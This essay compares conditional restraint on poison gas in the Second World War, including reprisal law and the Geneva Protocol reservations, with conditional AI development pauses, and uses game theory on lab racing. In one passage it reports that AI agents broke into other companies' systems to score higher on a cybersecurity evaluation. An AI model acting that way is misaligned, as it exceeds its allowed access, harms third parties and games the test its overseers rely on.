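# Restraint That Depends on Rivals, from Chemical Weapons in the Second World War to Conditional AI Pauses

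## What it means to hold back only if rivals do

Conditional restraint means holding back from an action as long as named rivals also hold back. Governments made such promises about poison gas and nuclear tests in the twentieth century. More recently, companies that train the most capable AI models have attached similar conditions to their statements about slowing down or stopping.

On 8 June 1943 President Franklin D. Roosevelt, responding to reports that the Axis powers were considering gas, declared that the United States would not use such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies". The U.S. Department of State quotes the declaration in *Geneva Protocol*, its history of the 1925 treaty against gas and bacteriological warfare. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI systems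 that help to build their successors. They wrote that in a world with working systems for checking on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The United States was not using gas when Roosevelt spoke, so his condition described how an existing restraint might end. A government that keeps his promise and cannot tell what the enemy intends leaves its gas in storage. Doubt has the opposite effect under Favaro and Clark's condition, which described how a restraint might begin, because Anthropic was not pausing when they wrote. A company in Anthropic's position that cannot tell whether a rival has stopped training goes on training.

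The wording also differs in strength. Roosevelt spoke "categorically", while Anthropic forecast what it would do in circumstances that did not yet exist. A writer in Lawfare read the company as prepared to halt its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably did the same, which is firmer than "we expect". Neither promise rested on a treaty. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, and Japan was the only other great power in that position.

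### The parts of the promise

A conditional promise has to specify what the promiser gives up, whose conduct counts, who judges that conduct, what happens after a breach, and how restraint then resumes. Both statements leave some of these points open.

Roosevelt gave up only the use of gas. Even the treaty would have left him free to make and store it, as Zanders (2026) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. A day after his statement, the US Chemical Warfare Service announced that the country was ready "to match the enemy", according to *Gas Warfare* in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age of 10 June 1943. Anthropic would give up some speed, but "slow down or temporarily pause" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to a complete stop.

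Roosevelt specified whose conduct counted. Any Axis power could trigger the response, and gas used against any of the United Nations, the countries allied against the Axis, would count as gas used against the United States. Anthropic's condition covers "other developers at or near the frontier," a group that a company joins by catching up, so a single newcomer could leave the condition unmet after everyone else had agreed.

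Roosevelt did not name a judge, which in practice left the decision to his own government. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not propose an adjudicator.

According to the newspaper report, Roosevelt also promised to answer a breach with "full and swift retaliation in kind" against munition centres, seaports and other military targets across the offending country. Anthropic did not describe how it would respond to a breach, though the natural reading is that it would start training again. Gas bombing punishes the violator, whereas a company that resumes training only withdraws its own concession, which deters cheating only if it happens before the cheat has built up a useful lead.

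Neither promise includes a way to restore restraint after it breaks down. Roosevelt did not explain how countries might go back to fighting without gas once they had started using it. Anthropic asks what would lift a pause, but that concerns its planned end rather than how to repair it after a violation or a false alarm.

### Stopping alone and stopping at a threshold

Restraint is unilateral when a country or company holds back whatever its rivals do. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, a promise that depended on the enemy's restraint. He also unilaterally renounced biological warfare. In AI, a company or country pauses unilaterally when it stops or slows development without waiting for any rival to do the same.

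The phrase "conditional pause" has another meaning, from a 2023 argument. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and urging governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. No lab stopped training and no government imposed a moratorium. *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*, an opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch, predicted that Anthropic's 2026 appeal would have the same result.

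Later in 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on pausing AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Nobody could be found to defend the letter's simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause would not delay them. Another objection, known as the "compute overhang", was that chips would keep improving during the pause and developers would then use the better hardware all at once, turning gradual progress into a jump. A third was that the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply, and would fall behind the rest.

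Several contributors wanted to pause later, when models became dangerous. One, an anonymous researcher at a large AI lab, called this a conditional pause. Evaluators would test a model for dangerous abilities, and development would stop at a set threshold and resume when the developer could show that it had dealt with the danger. A clearer name is a capability-triggered pause, which leaves "conditional pause" for one that depends on what rivals do. A company could in principle make a capability-triggered pause alone.

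A plan can also use both conditions, so that a pause starts when a model nears dangerous abilities and ends when a rival gets close. In what Alexander called the "surgical pause", the leading developer stops just before building something dangerous and spends its lead on safety research. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause lasts a little under two years.

### What a pause would stop, and why companies say they cannot do it alone

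Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed on what a successful pause would cover. Governments would ban the training of "frontier" models, for example any that used more computing power than GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that March. Work on smaller models and new uses of existing ones would continue, perhaps under a regulator. Governments would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them.

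By 2026 the discussion had moved towards pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without necessarily stopping it. In July Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Slowing new development does not make a model that is already too dangerous any safer.

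Companies argue that pausing alone would sacrifice a lot and achieve little. Favaro and Clark conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but argued that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. If a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might end up less safe.

A company can evidently stop alone for a while. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so. In July 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into other companies' systems to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, its chief executive Sam Altman said that the incident had forced it to pause its own model training. But a company doubts that a stop long enough to matter would leave the world any safer, because that depends on how its rivals would respond.

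### Two games

Game theorists model this problem with two simple games. In each, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or race. Here the players are labs A and B, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. From best to worst, they are: racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and holding back alone.

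A's promise to hold back if B does is weak in this game, because A still does better by racing once B has held back. Repeated play can change that by letting B respond to a breach in the next round.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia's payoffs, with hunting the stag relabelled as holding back, are:

| | B holds back | B races |
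|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3 for certain, so A should hold back only when p is above three quarters. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, will race.

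A conditional promise suits this second situation, since each player wants to keep it once the other does. But it does not settle which equilibrium they reach, because two sides that each promise to hold back only if the other does can keep their word either by both holding back or by both carrying on. In 1943 the United States and Germany were already refraining from using gas against each other, whereas the AI companies of 2026 start from the equilibrium in which everyone carries on.

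Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Favaro and Clark's remark that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" also suggests one, because a company that continued while others paused could inherit the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), sets out the pro-racing position as a prisoner's dilemma but rejects the payoffs it assumes. The paper argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its rewards may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

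Adding the first of those objections to the prisoner's dilemma above shows how much it could matter. Suppose that whenever anyone races, both labs lose an additional amount c on average, because a disaster would ruin them both. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but breaking away alone is now worth 5 − c, mutual racing 1 − c, and holding back alone −c. While c is below 2, racing still dominates. Once c passes 2, mutual restraint beats breaking away and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a lab that holds back alone faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the race. But as c grows, a lab needs less confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. The probability it assigns to its rival's restraint, p, must exceed 1/(c − 1), which is one half when c is 3 and one quarter when c is 5.

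In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a related pattern in a much fuller model. Two firms continuously adjust their speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety. Of the two patterns of play they consider, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and pacing are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end. So much of the disagreement over which game the labs are playing is about how large c is and whether the people running the labs believe it is that large.

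### Three tests

Conditional restraint is stable if, once everyone is holding back, each side prefers to continue. That depends mostly on what each side would gain or lose by ending its restraint. Mistakes matter too, because one false report of a gas attack, or one AI training run that a rival misreads, could end restraint that both sides wanted to keep.

Each side must also be able to find out whether its rivals are holding back, soon enough to respond. Favaro and Clark thought this was much harder for AI than for earlier weapons, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Carlsmith adds that research into better algorithms is harder to monitor than access to computing power. Even temporary concealment is a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the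 harder pacing is to sustain.

The last test is whether a party can use its pledge, or the condition attached to it, to hide or excuse conduct that the pledge seems to rule out. One way is to promise a pause and secretly keep racing. A company can also do this without lying, by promising to stop when all its rivals verifiably stop while expecting that they never will. It then gets credit for caution without having to slow down. Until the condition is met, it behaves the same as a company that made the promise in good faith. Better evidence of good faith would be whether it spends money and political effort on making the condition achievable, for instance by opening its own training runs to inspection before anyone else does.

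## What the law of war allows after an enemy's breach

In 1943 Roosevelt promised to answer gas with gas. Whether a government may lawfully do that depends on whether a rule of war still binds it after the enemy breaks the rule. Usually it does, and a soldier on trial for a war crime can't defend himself by pointing out that the other side did the same. There are two old exceptions. A government may temporarily break a rule to make the enemy obey the law, which is called a belligerent reprisal. It may also have joined a treaty on the condition that the treaty stops binding it once an enemy breaks it, which is called a reciprocity reservation.

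### The conditions for a reprisal

*Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains the doctrine. A reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of war, but that a government commits to make an enemy stop violating that law. Much of what people call retaliation does not qualify. Bombing an enemy barracks in answer to an earlier raid is not a reprisal, because the barracks was already a lawful target. Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats, is not a reprisal either.

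The usual modern reference on reprisals is Rule 145 in a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) of customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice even without a treaty. In the version given by the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the rule is only that reprisals "are subject to stringent conditions" where international law does not ban them outright. The conditions themselves come from the ICRC's commentary and a line of court judgments.

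A government may carry out a reprisal only if the enemy has already committed a serious violation, and only to bring the enemy back to compliance. It therefore cannot strike early because it thinks the enemy is about to cheat. It also cannot retaliate for a violation that is over and unlikely to recur, because that would be revenge. The Lieber Code, the Union's rules of war in the American Civil War, also demanded "careful inquiry into the real occurrence", which guards against acting on rumour.

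A reprisal must be a last resort. The government must first try protests, threats or other lawful pressure, and warn the enemy what will follow if it does not stop. Without these requirements, a government could treat a breach as an excuse to use a weapon it already wanted to use. The warning also gives the enemy time to explain if the breach was an accident.

The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation but need not be the same kind of act. In the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals with Weapons* (2025), law professor Stuart Casey-Maslen gives the example of a state whose captured soldiers are being tortured. That state may never torture in return, but it could potentially use expanding bullets against enemy troops in battle. Proportionality is the vaguest of the conditions because nobody has a scale for comparing those two harms.

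Only the highest level of government may order a reprisal, which in Britain means the Cabinet. Troops who have just lost friends to an illegal weapon are badly placed to judge the right response, and a local commander may not know whether diplomats have already persuaded the enemy to stop.

Finally, the reprisal must end once the enemy complies. Otherwise, a single violation could free a state from a rule for the rest of the war. President Lincoln included this limit in an order of July 1863, after Confederate forces had enslaved captured Black soldiers. For each soldier they enslaved, a Confederate prisoner would do hard labour until they released that soldier. The order would be illegal today because states have since banned all reprisals against prisoners.

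Lindsay Moir, a law professor at the University of Hull, counts seven conditions for a reprisal in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*. He treats the earlier violation and the aim as separate conditions, and adds another for giving notice and announcing the act as a reprisal. A government that keeps its reprisal secret cannot use it to influence the enemy, but it can still call the act a reprisal later, when someone accuses it of a crime.

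### Naulilaa and the war-crimes trials

The leading case on reprisals began with a misunderstanding caused by a bad interpreter. In October 1914, when Germany and Portugal were not at war, a German official named Schultze-Jena came to the Angolan border from German South West Africa, now Namibia, with about twenty men, hoping to arrange food imports and a postal route. On 19 October he rode to the Portuguese fort at Naulilaa, believing that a Portuguese captain was waiting for him there. The captain was at another post about 50 kilometres away. When Schultze-Jena tried to leave, a Portuguese lieutenant seized his bridle. According to the Portuguese witnesses, Schultze-Jena then aimed his carbine, and the lieutenant ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died, and the Portuguese interned the interpreter and a soldier.

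The German governor ordered reprisals. Between 31 October and 18 December, German troops attacked several Portuguese forts and posts, ending with Naulilaa. Portugal claimed compensation after the war, and in July 1928 three Swiss arbitrators ruled in its favour. Their award, de Meuron, Guex and Fazy's *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), rejected the German defence on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

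The arbitrators found that Portugal had committed no unlawful act, because the deaths resulted from confusion and a neutral state may disarm and intern foreign troops who enter its territory. They also found that Germany had made no demand before it attacked. Germany argued that its governor had broadcast news of the killings to his own posts by uncoded radio, so the Portuguese could have heard it. The arbitrators replied that reporting a grievance to one's own officials is not making a demand of another state, and that an envoy could easily have carried a letter to a Portuguese post. Lastly, they found the six German attacks plainly out of proportion to the incident. Some recent writers no longer required proportionality, so the arbitrators held only that a reprisal out of all proportion to its cause is illegal, whatever the exact rule.

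The award also covers an incident two months earlier on the border between German East Africa and Mozambique. A German post commander, misled by a rumour that Portugal had entered the war, raided the Portuguese post at Maziua and killed the sergeant in charge. His governor apologised at once, offered to return the captured weapons and opened an inquiry, and the affair went no further. After Naulilaa, the authorities of German South West Africa and Angola did not communicate about what had happened.

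After the Second World War, defendants tried to excuse massacres as reprisals. The US tribunal that tried Otto Ohlendorf and other leaders of the SS killing squads considered the killing of 2,100 Jews, supposedly in reprisal for the deaths of 21 German soldiers. Schmitt cites it as an example of obvious disproportion. In the appeal of the SS police chief Hans Rauter, Dutch judges held that a true reprisal responds to an enemy state's unlawful act, while what Rauter called reprisals responded to hostile acts by people living under occupation. Norwegian judges held that an occupier must announce its reprisals publicly, because otherwise they cannot change the enemy's conduct.

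None of these courts abolished reprisals. In a passage that Schmitt quotes, a French military tribunal at Dijon accepted that the law still recognised reprisals, within limits, since nobody could deny "the effect of their use and of the fear of their being used".

### Treaties that lapse

A reprisal suspends a duty without ending it. France and Britain wanted more freedom than that when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, so each attached a reservation. The Protocol would bind them only towards other states that had joined it, and would stop binding them towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, did not respect its ban.

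Many other governments made similar reservations. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?*, an article on the law of reprisals, uses the phrase "prohibition on the first use of gas" for the result. The Protocol bans the use of gas in war, but the reservation exempts use against an enemy that has already used it, leaving only a promise not to use gas first. A government that replies with gas under the reservation does not breach the Protocol, so it does not need to justify its reply as a reprisal. It therefore does not have to meet the reprisal doctrine's requirements to warn the enemy, keep the reply proportionate and stop when the enemy stops.

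The Protocol did not cover making or storing gas. The reservation gave stockpiles a lawful purpose, because a state needs gas to reply in kind. Governments could therefore prepare for gas warfare while keeping their word, as the main belligerents of the Second World War did. A rival could learn very little from a large stockpile, because a country would need one whether it planned to strike first or only to reply.

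If one member of an alliance used gas, the reservation also left Britain free to use it against the others, including any that had kept the rule. Reprisal law is less settled on this point. Schmitt reports that the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein would allow reprisals against an ally of the offending state, whereas the ICRC considers the practice no longer valid.

### One breach under three rules

Many AI pledges work in a third way, in which the duty starts only when others act. For example, Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same.

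Applying all three to the same breach shows how they differ. Suppose A and B are at war, and one of B's commanders fires gas shells at A's trenches without orders. Four days later B's government apologises, and its forces use no more gas. In the last column of the table, A had said only that it would give up gas once B verifiably did.

| | Reprisal | Reservation | Duty that has not started |
|---|---|---|---|
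| **A's duty before the shells** | Do not use gas | Do not use gas | None |
| **A's duty the next day** | Do not use gas, unless protests and warnings fail | None towards B | None |
| **Limits on A's reply** | Proportionate, and only on government orders | None under the Protocol | None |
| **A's duty after the apology** | Do not use gas | Unclear | None, until B verifiably gives up gas |

Under the reprisal rules, A never gains the right to use gas, because B apologizes before A has run out of other options. If B had kept firing, A's government could have ordered gas attacks of a similar scale on B's troops, but only until B stopped.

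Under the reservation, one unauthorised barrage by B frees A to use gas from the first shell, and A may continue for months. If B has the same reservation and denies that the barrage happened, it will see A's reply as the first use and consider itself free to use gas too. The reservation doesn't provide a way to restore the ban, so the two governments would have to negotiate one.

Under the third arrangement, the shells do not change A's obligations, because it had none. The burden of proof is also reversed. Germany lost its case over Naulilaa because Portugal had not broken the law, and a state relying on a reservation likewise needs an actual breach. A government whose duty has not started remains unbound as long as there is no proof that its rival is complying, so a rumour of a breach or a lack of inspectors is enough.

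An AI company's options after catching a rival in a secret training run would likewise depend on the terms of the pause. Under terms like those for reprisals, the company would have to give notice, could resume training only on a comparable scale, and would have to stop when the rival stopped. Under terms like the reservation's, it could abandon the pause altogether. If the pause had never started, the company would carry on training.

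Companies that did pause would have to write any limits on their responses themselves. The law of war restricts reprisals because a reprisal breaks a rule, whereas a company that resumes training after a voluntary pause usually breaks none, so its response is closer to retorsion. Copying the reprisal conditions would protect against false alarms, but it would also delay a company's response. An army still has its gas shells after a week of protests, but a company that spends months on inquiries and warnings may find that its rival has pulled ahead.

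### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

States have increasingly restricted reprisals since 1929, when they banned them against prisoners of war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended the ban to cover the wounded and sick, medical staff, and civilians in enemy hands, and a 1954 convention extended it to cultural property. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplemented the Geneva Conventions, extended it to civilians in general, along with civilian property, food and water supplies, the natural environment, and installations such as dams and nuclear power stations. Moir notes that for a state bound by all these treaties, about the only targets left for reprisals are ones it may lawfully attack anyway, where a reprisal would mean using an otherwise forbidden weapon or method.

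A serious breach of a treaty by one party can generally entitle the others to suspend or end it. Article 60(5) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for the protections of people in humanitarian treaties, including the bans on reprisals. A state therefore cannot escape those protections by suspending the treaty in response to an enemy's breach.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the Geneva Protocol. Its 193 parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, which, as Casey-Maslen explains, rules out chemical reprisals. They may not make or store the weapons either. The convention also allows no reservations to its articles, so members cannot reserve a right to retaliate, as France and Britain did under the protocol. Russia has been accused of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, to drive Ukrainian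 soldiers out of their trenches. The convention bars Ukraine from replying in kind, which the protocol with a British-style reservation would have allowed.

A state under pressure may still suspend an unconditional promise. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase. Ukraine is a party to it, but Russia, which has laid mines across Ukrainian territory, is not. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty because of a "fundamental change of circumstances". Casey-Maslen considers this unlawful, because the countries that negotiated the treaty plainly had war in mind. They specified that a state that tries to withdraw during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

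Some governments have also kept the option of reprisals. When states voted on the 1977 ban on reprisals against civilians, 77 voted for it, 16 abstained and only France voted against. Additional Protocol I, which contains the ban, now has 174 parties. Germany, Italy and Egypt declared when they joined that they would answer serious violations with all means "admissible under international law". Moir finds these declarations ambiguous, since the treaty makes reprisals against civilians inadmissible.

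Britain was more direct, and in effect used a reservation to keep its right to reprisals. It accepted the rules protecting civilians on the basis that any enemy "will itself scrupulously observe those obligations". Britain's duty does not lapse after a breach, although the wording resembles the reservation of the 1920s. Any reprisal requires a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government, must be proportionate, and must end once the violations stop.

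The United States never joined the protocol. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war repeats an argument from 1987 that the protocol's ban on reprisals removes "a significant deterrent that protects civilians". The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2000 that customary law now bans reprisals against all civilians, which would also bind states outside the treaty. Britain rejected that reasoning, and the ICRC sees only a trend toward such a ban. Moir thinks the customary ban probably exists or is developing, but that Britain and the United States have objected so consistently that it probably does not bind them.

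### Reprisals as enforcement

The basic objection to reprisals is that they fall mainly on people who did not commit the violation, because, as Crimes of War notes, they usually cannot reach those who did. The German attacks of 1914 harmed people who had nothing to do with the shooting at Naulilaa. According to the history *Naulila 1914*, African forces used the Portuguese defeat to drive the colonial troops out of southern Angola, and in 1915 Portugal sent an army that eventually occupied the whole territory of the Kwanyama, who had led the revolt.

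Reprisals also tend to escalate. A government that believes its first act was lawful will see the reprisal as an unprovoked crime and answer with its own reprisal. Schmitt gives the bombing of cities in the Second World War as an example. The inquiry and the warning should prevent this, but only if the two sides can agree on what happened.

Defenders of reprisals reply that without them there may be nothing to enforce the law during a war. The Lieber Code says that a "reckless enemy" often leaves no other protection against further outrages. The Yugoslavia tribunal answered that prosecuting war criminals was becoming an effective alternative. That is a weak answer for a government under attack, because prosecutors need suspects in custody, which often means waiting until the war is over.

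The record does not show that reprisals bring about compliance either. States have rarely claimed a right to reprisal since 1949. The main exception is the Iran–Iraq War, in which both sides attacked cities and described the attacks as reprisals. They made this claim to the United Nations in 1983 and were still making it in 1987, so four years of claimed reprisals had evidently not brought compliance.

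Francesco Romani of the Geneva Academy, a centre for the law of war, thinks enforcement is the wrong test for reprisals. In the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025), he argues that armies also retaliate to restore equality with the enemy or to show how they interpret a disputed rule. In the spring of 2025, both Russia and Ukraine spoke of "symmetrical responses" to each other's attacks. If Romani is right, better courts would not end reprisals. His closing essay, *Concluding Thoughts*, also for the Lieber Institute, recommends giving enemies ways to discuss what the rules mean while the fighting continues.

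Veronika Bílková, who teaches law in Prague, accepts much of this as a description of how armies behave. But in the Lieber Institute's *Enforcement, Reciprocity, and the Elusive NIAC Dimension*, she objects to building it into the law, because armies would then be bargaining over the protection of civilians in the middle of a war. Her objection is strongest when the people at risk have no say in the dispute, as with civilians under bombardment, or the public if AI companies responded to one another's breaches by resuming a dangerous race.

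## How gas stayed unused in the Second World War

Britain, Germany and the United States each held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and each had promised not to use it first. None of them used it against the others in battle. But Japan used gas in China during the war, Germany used it to murder Jews, and promises to restrict submarines and bombing broke down within a year. These contrasts help separate the fear of retaliation with gas from the other reasons for not using it.

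### Stocks and warnings

The United States had produced some 135,000 tons of war gases by mid-1945, compared with roughly 70,000 for Germany, 40,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan, according to the historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). Most of the American effort came late. Until the mid-1930s the Army's Chemical Warfare Service had about $1.5 million a year and 500 personnel. In 1942 it received a billion dollars and employed more than 60,000 people, though it also made incendiary bombs and flamethrowers.

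When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first, as they had already agreed under the Geneva Protocol. The United States, like Japan, had never ratified the Protocol, so American policy was still undecided after Pearl Harbor. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted to announce that the country would observe the ban anyway. Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought the government should say nothing, because an announcement might start a domestic debate, delay gas production and make America look weak. He pointed to Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China, and argued that "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation".

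Britain gave the first warning, on behalf of the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the Soviet government feared a German gas attack, and Churchill privately assured Stalin that Britain would treat gas used against the Soviet Union as gas used against itself. In a telegram of 9 April, held by the Churchill Archives Centre (1942), he promised to warn Germany and Finland publicly in early May. British codebreakers had also deciphered a German message that might have referred to preparations for a gas attack. Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence to ward off*, argues that the message was enough to make Churchill give the warning publicly, even though doing so might reveal that Britain was reading German signals.

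The British chiefs of staff feared that the promise could lead to gas warfare at once, and some objected that Britain could not verify a Soviet report of German gas use. In his broadcast of 10 May, published as *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (1942), Churchill said that Britain would not use gas unless Germany did so first, and that it would answer an "unprovoked" gas attack on the Russians with gas attacks on military targets across Germany. He partly met the objection by saying that Britain would act only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler was responsible, so Stalin's word alone could not commit Britain. After a day's silence, German radio replied that Germany would abide by its pledge of 1939, according to an April 1943 newspaper report also headed *Gas Warfare*.

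Roosevelt gave his first warning in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*. If Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, he said, the United States would answer with "retaliation in kind and in full measure". He received further reports of Japanese gas attacks but did not retaliate. He and his advisers attributed the attacks to local commanders, and Bernstein thinks they were right. But according to an account excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander of the Southern China Area Army use gas, so a local commander could have been acting with permission from the top.

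The journal article *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* likewise finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy. Roosevelt's statement made no exception for local commanders, but his government also judged whether Japan had met the condition for retaliation, and it could be lenient. That leniency avoided a gas war over scattered incidents, but it also showed Japan that gassing Chinese troops carried less risk than the statement implied.

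In June 1943 Roosevelt extended the warning to every Axis power and, in the same declaration, promised not to use gas first. Berlin radio denied that the Axis planned to use gas. According to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943), the station accused the Allies of "creating an alibi" for using forbidden weapons themselves. A suspicious enemy can interpret a promise to retaliate as groundwork for a false accusation.

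### The fear of a reply

The case for deterrence is strongest for the period around D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The German army was by then mostly defending, and gas would have helped it. After the war, an American chemical-warfare expert concluded that German gas could have delayed the landing by six months, long enough for Germany to complete more of its new rockets and flying bombs. Germany did not use gas. Britain and the United States had together produced about two and a half times as much gas as Germany, and their bombers could reach German cities far more easily than German bombers could reach theirs.

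The same calculation restrained the Americans in the Pacific, partly because Germany could retaliate on Japan's behalf. In November 1943 they suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, a Pacific atoll, and Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked the Army to start using gas against Japan. He argued that the Japanese could not retaliate, because the United States controlled the air. Major General Thomas Handy, of the Army's Operations Division, answered that Germany might then use gas against the troops due to land in France.

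Gas also gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Lieutenant General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, thought that an attacker could choose the time and place, while a defender could not keep every soldier ready. Both sides therefore had reason to be nervous, but a surprise gas attack would have hit troops in the field and left the enemy's stocks and bombers largely intact. The victim could still have retaliated the next week, so fear of retaliation remained a reason not to strike first.

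Deterrence does not fully explain why gas stayed unused. Both sides bombed cities even though they expected retaliation. By spring 1945 Germany had little left to lose from Allied gas, yet its army still did not use gas.

### Whether gas was worth using

Another explanation is that gas did not suit the war Germany was fighting. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, an article from early in the war, observed that mustard gas, which lingers on the ground, would have slowed the Germans' own advance, and that cold weather had made it less effective in Russia that winter. The one place Germany might have found gas useful was Britain, where it had lost control of the air. According to the abstract of Legro's *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), many of the newest agents were not available in deliverable form when war began. Early victories and a growing shortage of raw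 materials then led Germany to give gas less attention, apart from any fear of retaliation.

This explanation works well for 1939 to 1941, when Germany was advancing. It is weaker for 1944, when the defenders wanted to slow the enemy down. It also doesn't explain why the armies that were losing in the early years didn't use gas, since they had good reason to slow the Germans. The New Republic suggested that Britain, afraid of gas attacks on its own cities, might have asked its allies not to use it, or that those countries were unprepared.

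In American Heritage's *Poison Gas*, a reader of Bernstein's article objected more broadly that gas needs clear weather and almost no wind, and that it contaminates ground the attacker's own troops must later cross. The reader concluded that it was practical only against places the victor did not mean to occupy. Replying in *Poison Gas*, Bernstein accepted that the problems were serious, but noted that the American generals who wanted gas in 1945 did not seem worried by them, perhaps because they planned to drop it from the air well before their infantry attacked.

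### Accidents that spread and accidents that did not

None of this explains why the restraint survived mistakes. Several times during the war, gas escaped or somebody used it without authority, and either side could have treated this as a breach. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) compared these incidents with others involving submarines and bombers. Governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas before the war, and Britain and Germany began it under mutual limits on all three. He argued that differences in what was at stake could not explain why only the limits on gas lasted, because the enemies and the war were the same in all three cases.

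He tested four explanations of how accidents lead to escalation:

- **Friction**, the term of the Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz, means the confusion of war. Escalation should be likeliest where operations are complicated, the fighting is intense and information is poor.
- **The security dilemma** arises when one side's precautions frighten the other. Escalation should be likeliest where striking first pays.
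- **Traditional organisation theory** assumes that all armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack. They should escalate with any weapon they have routines for using.
- **Organisational culture** means an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service should seize on an enemy's mistake if the forbidden weapon fits those beliefs, and excuse the mistake if it does not.

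The table gives Legro's predictions for whether an accident or escalation would follow in each case.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarine and the liner *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine and the liner *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| British submarine and HMS *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
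| Britain after the raid on London | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany after the raids on its cities | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture fits all seven outcomes. Traditional organisation theory fits three, and friction and the security dilemma fit two each.

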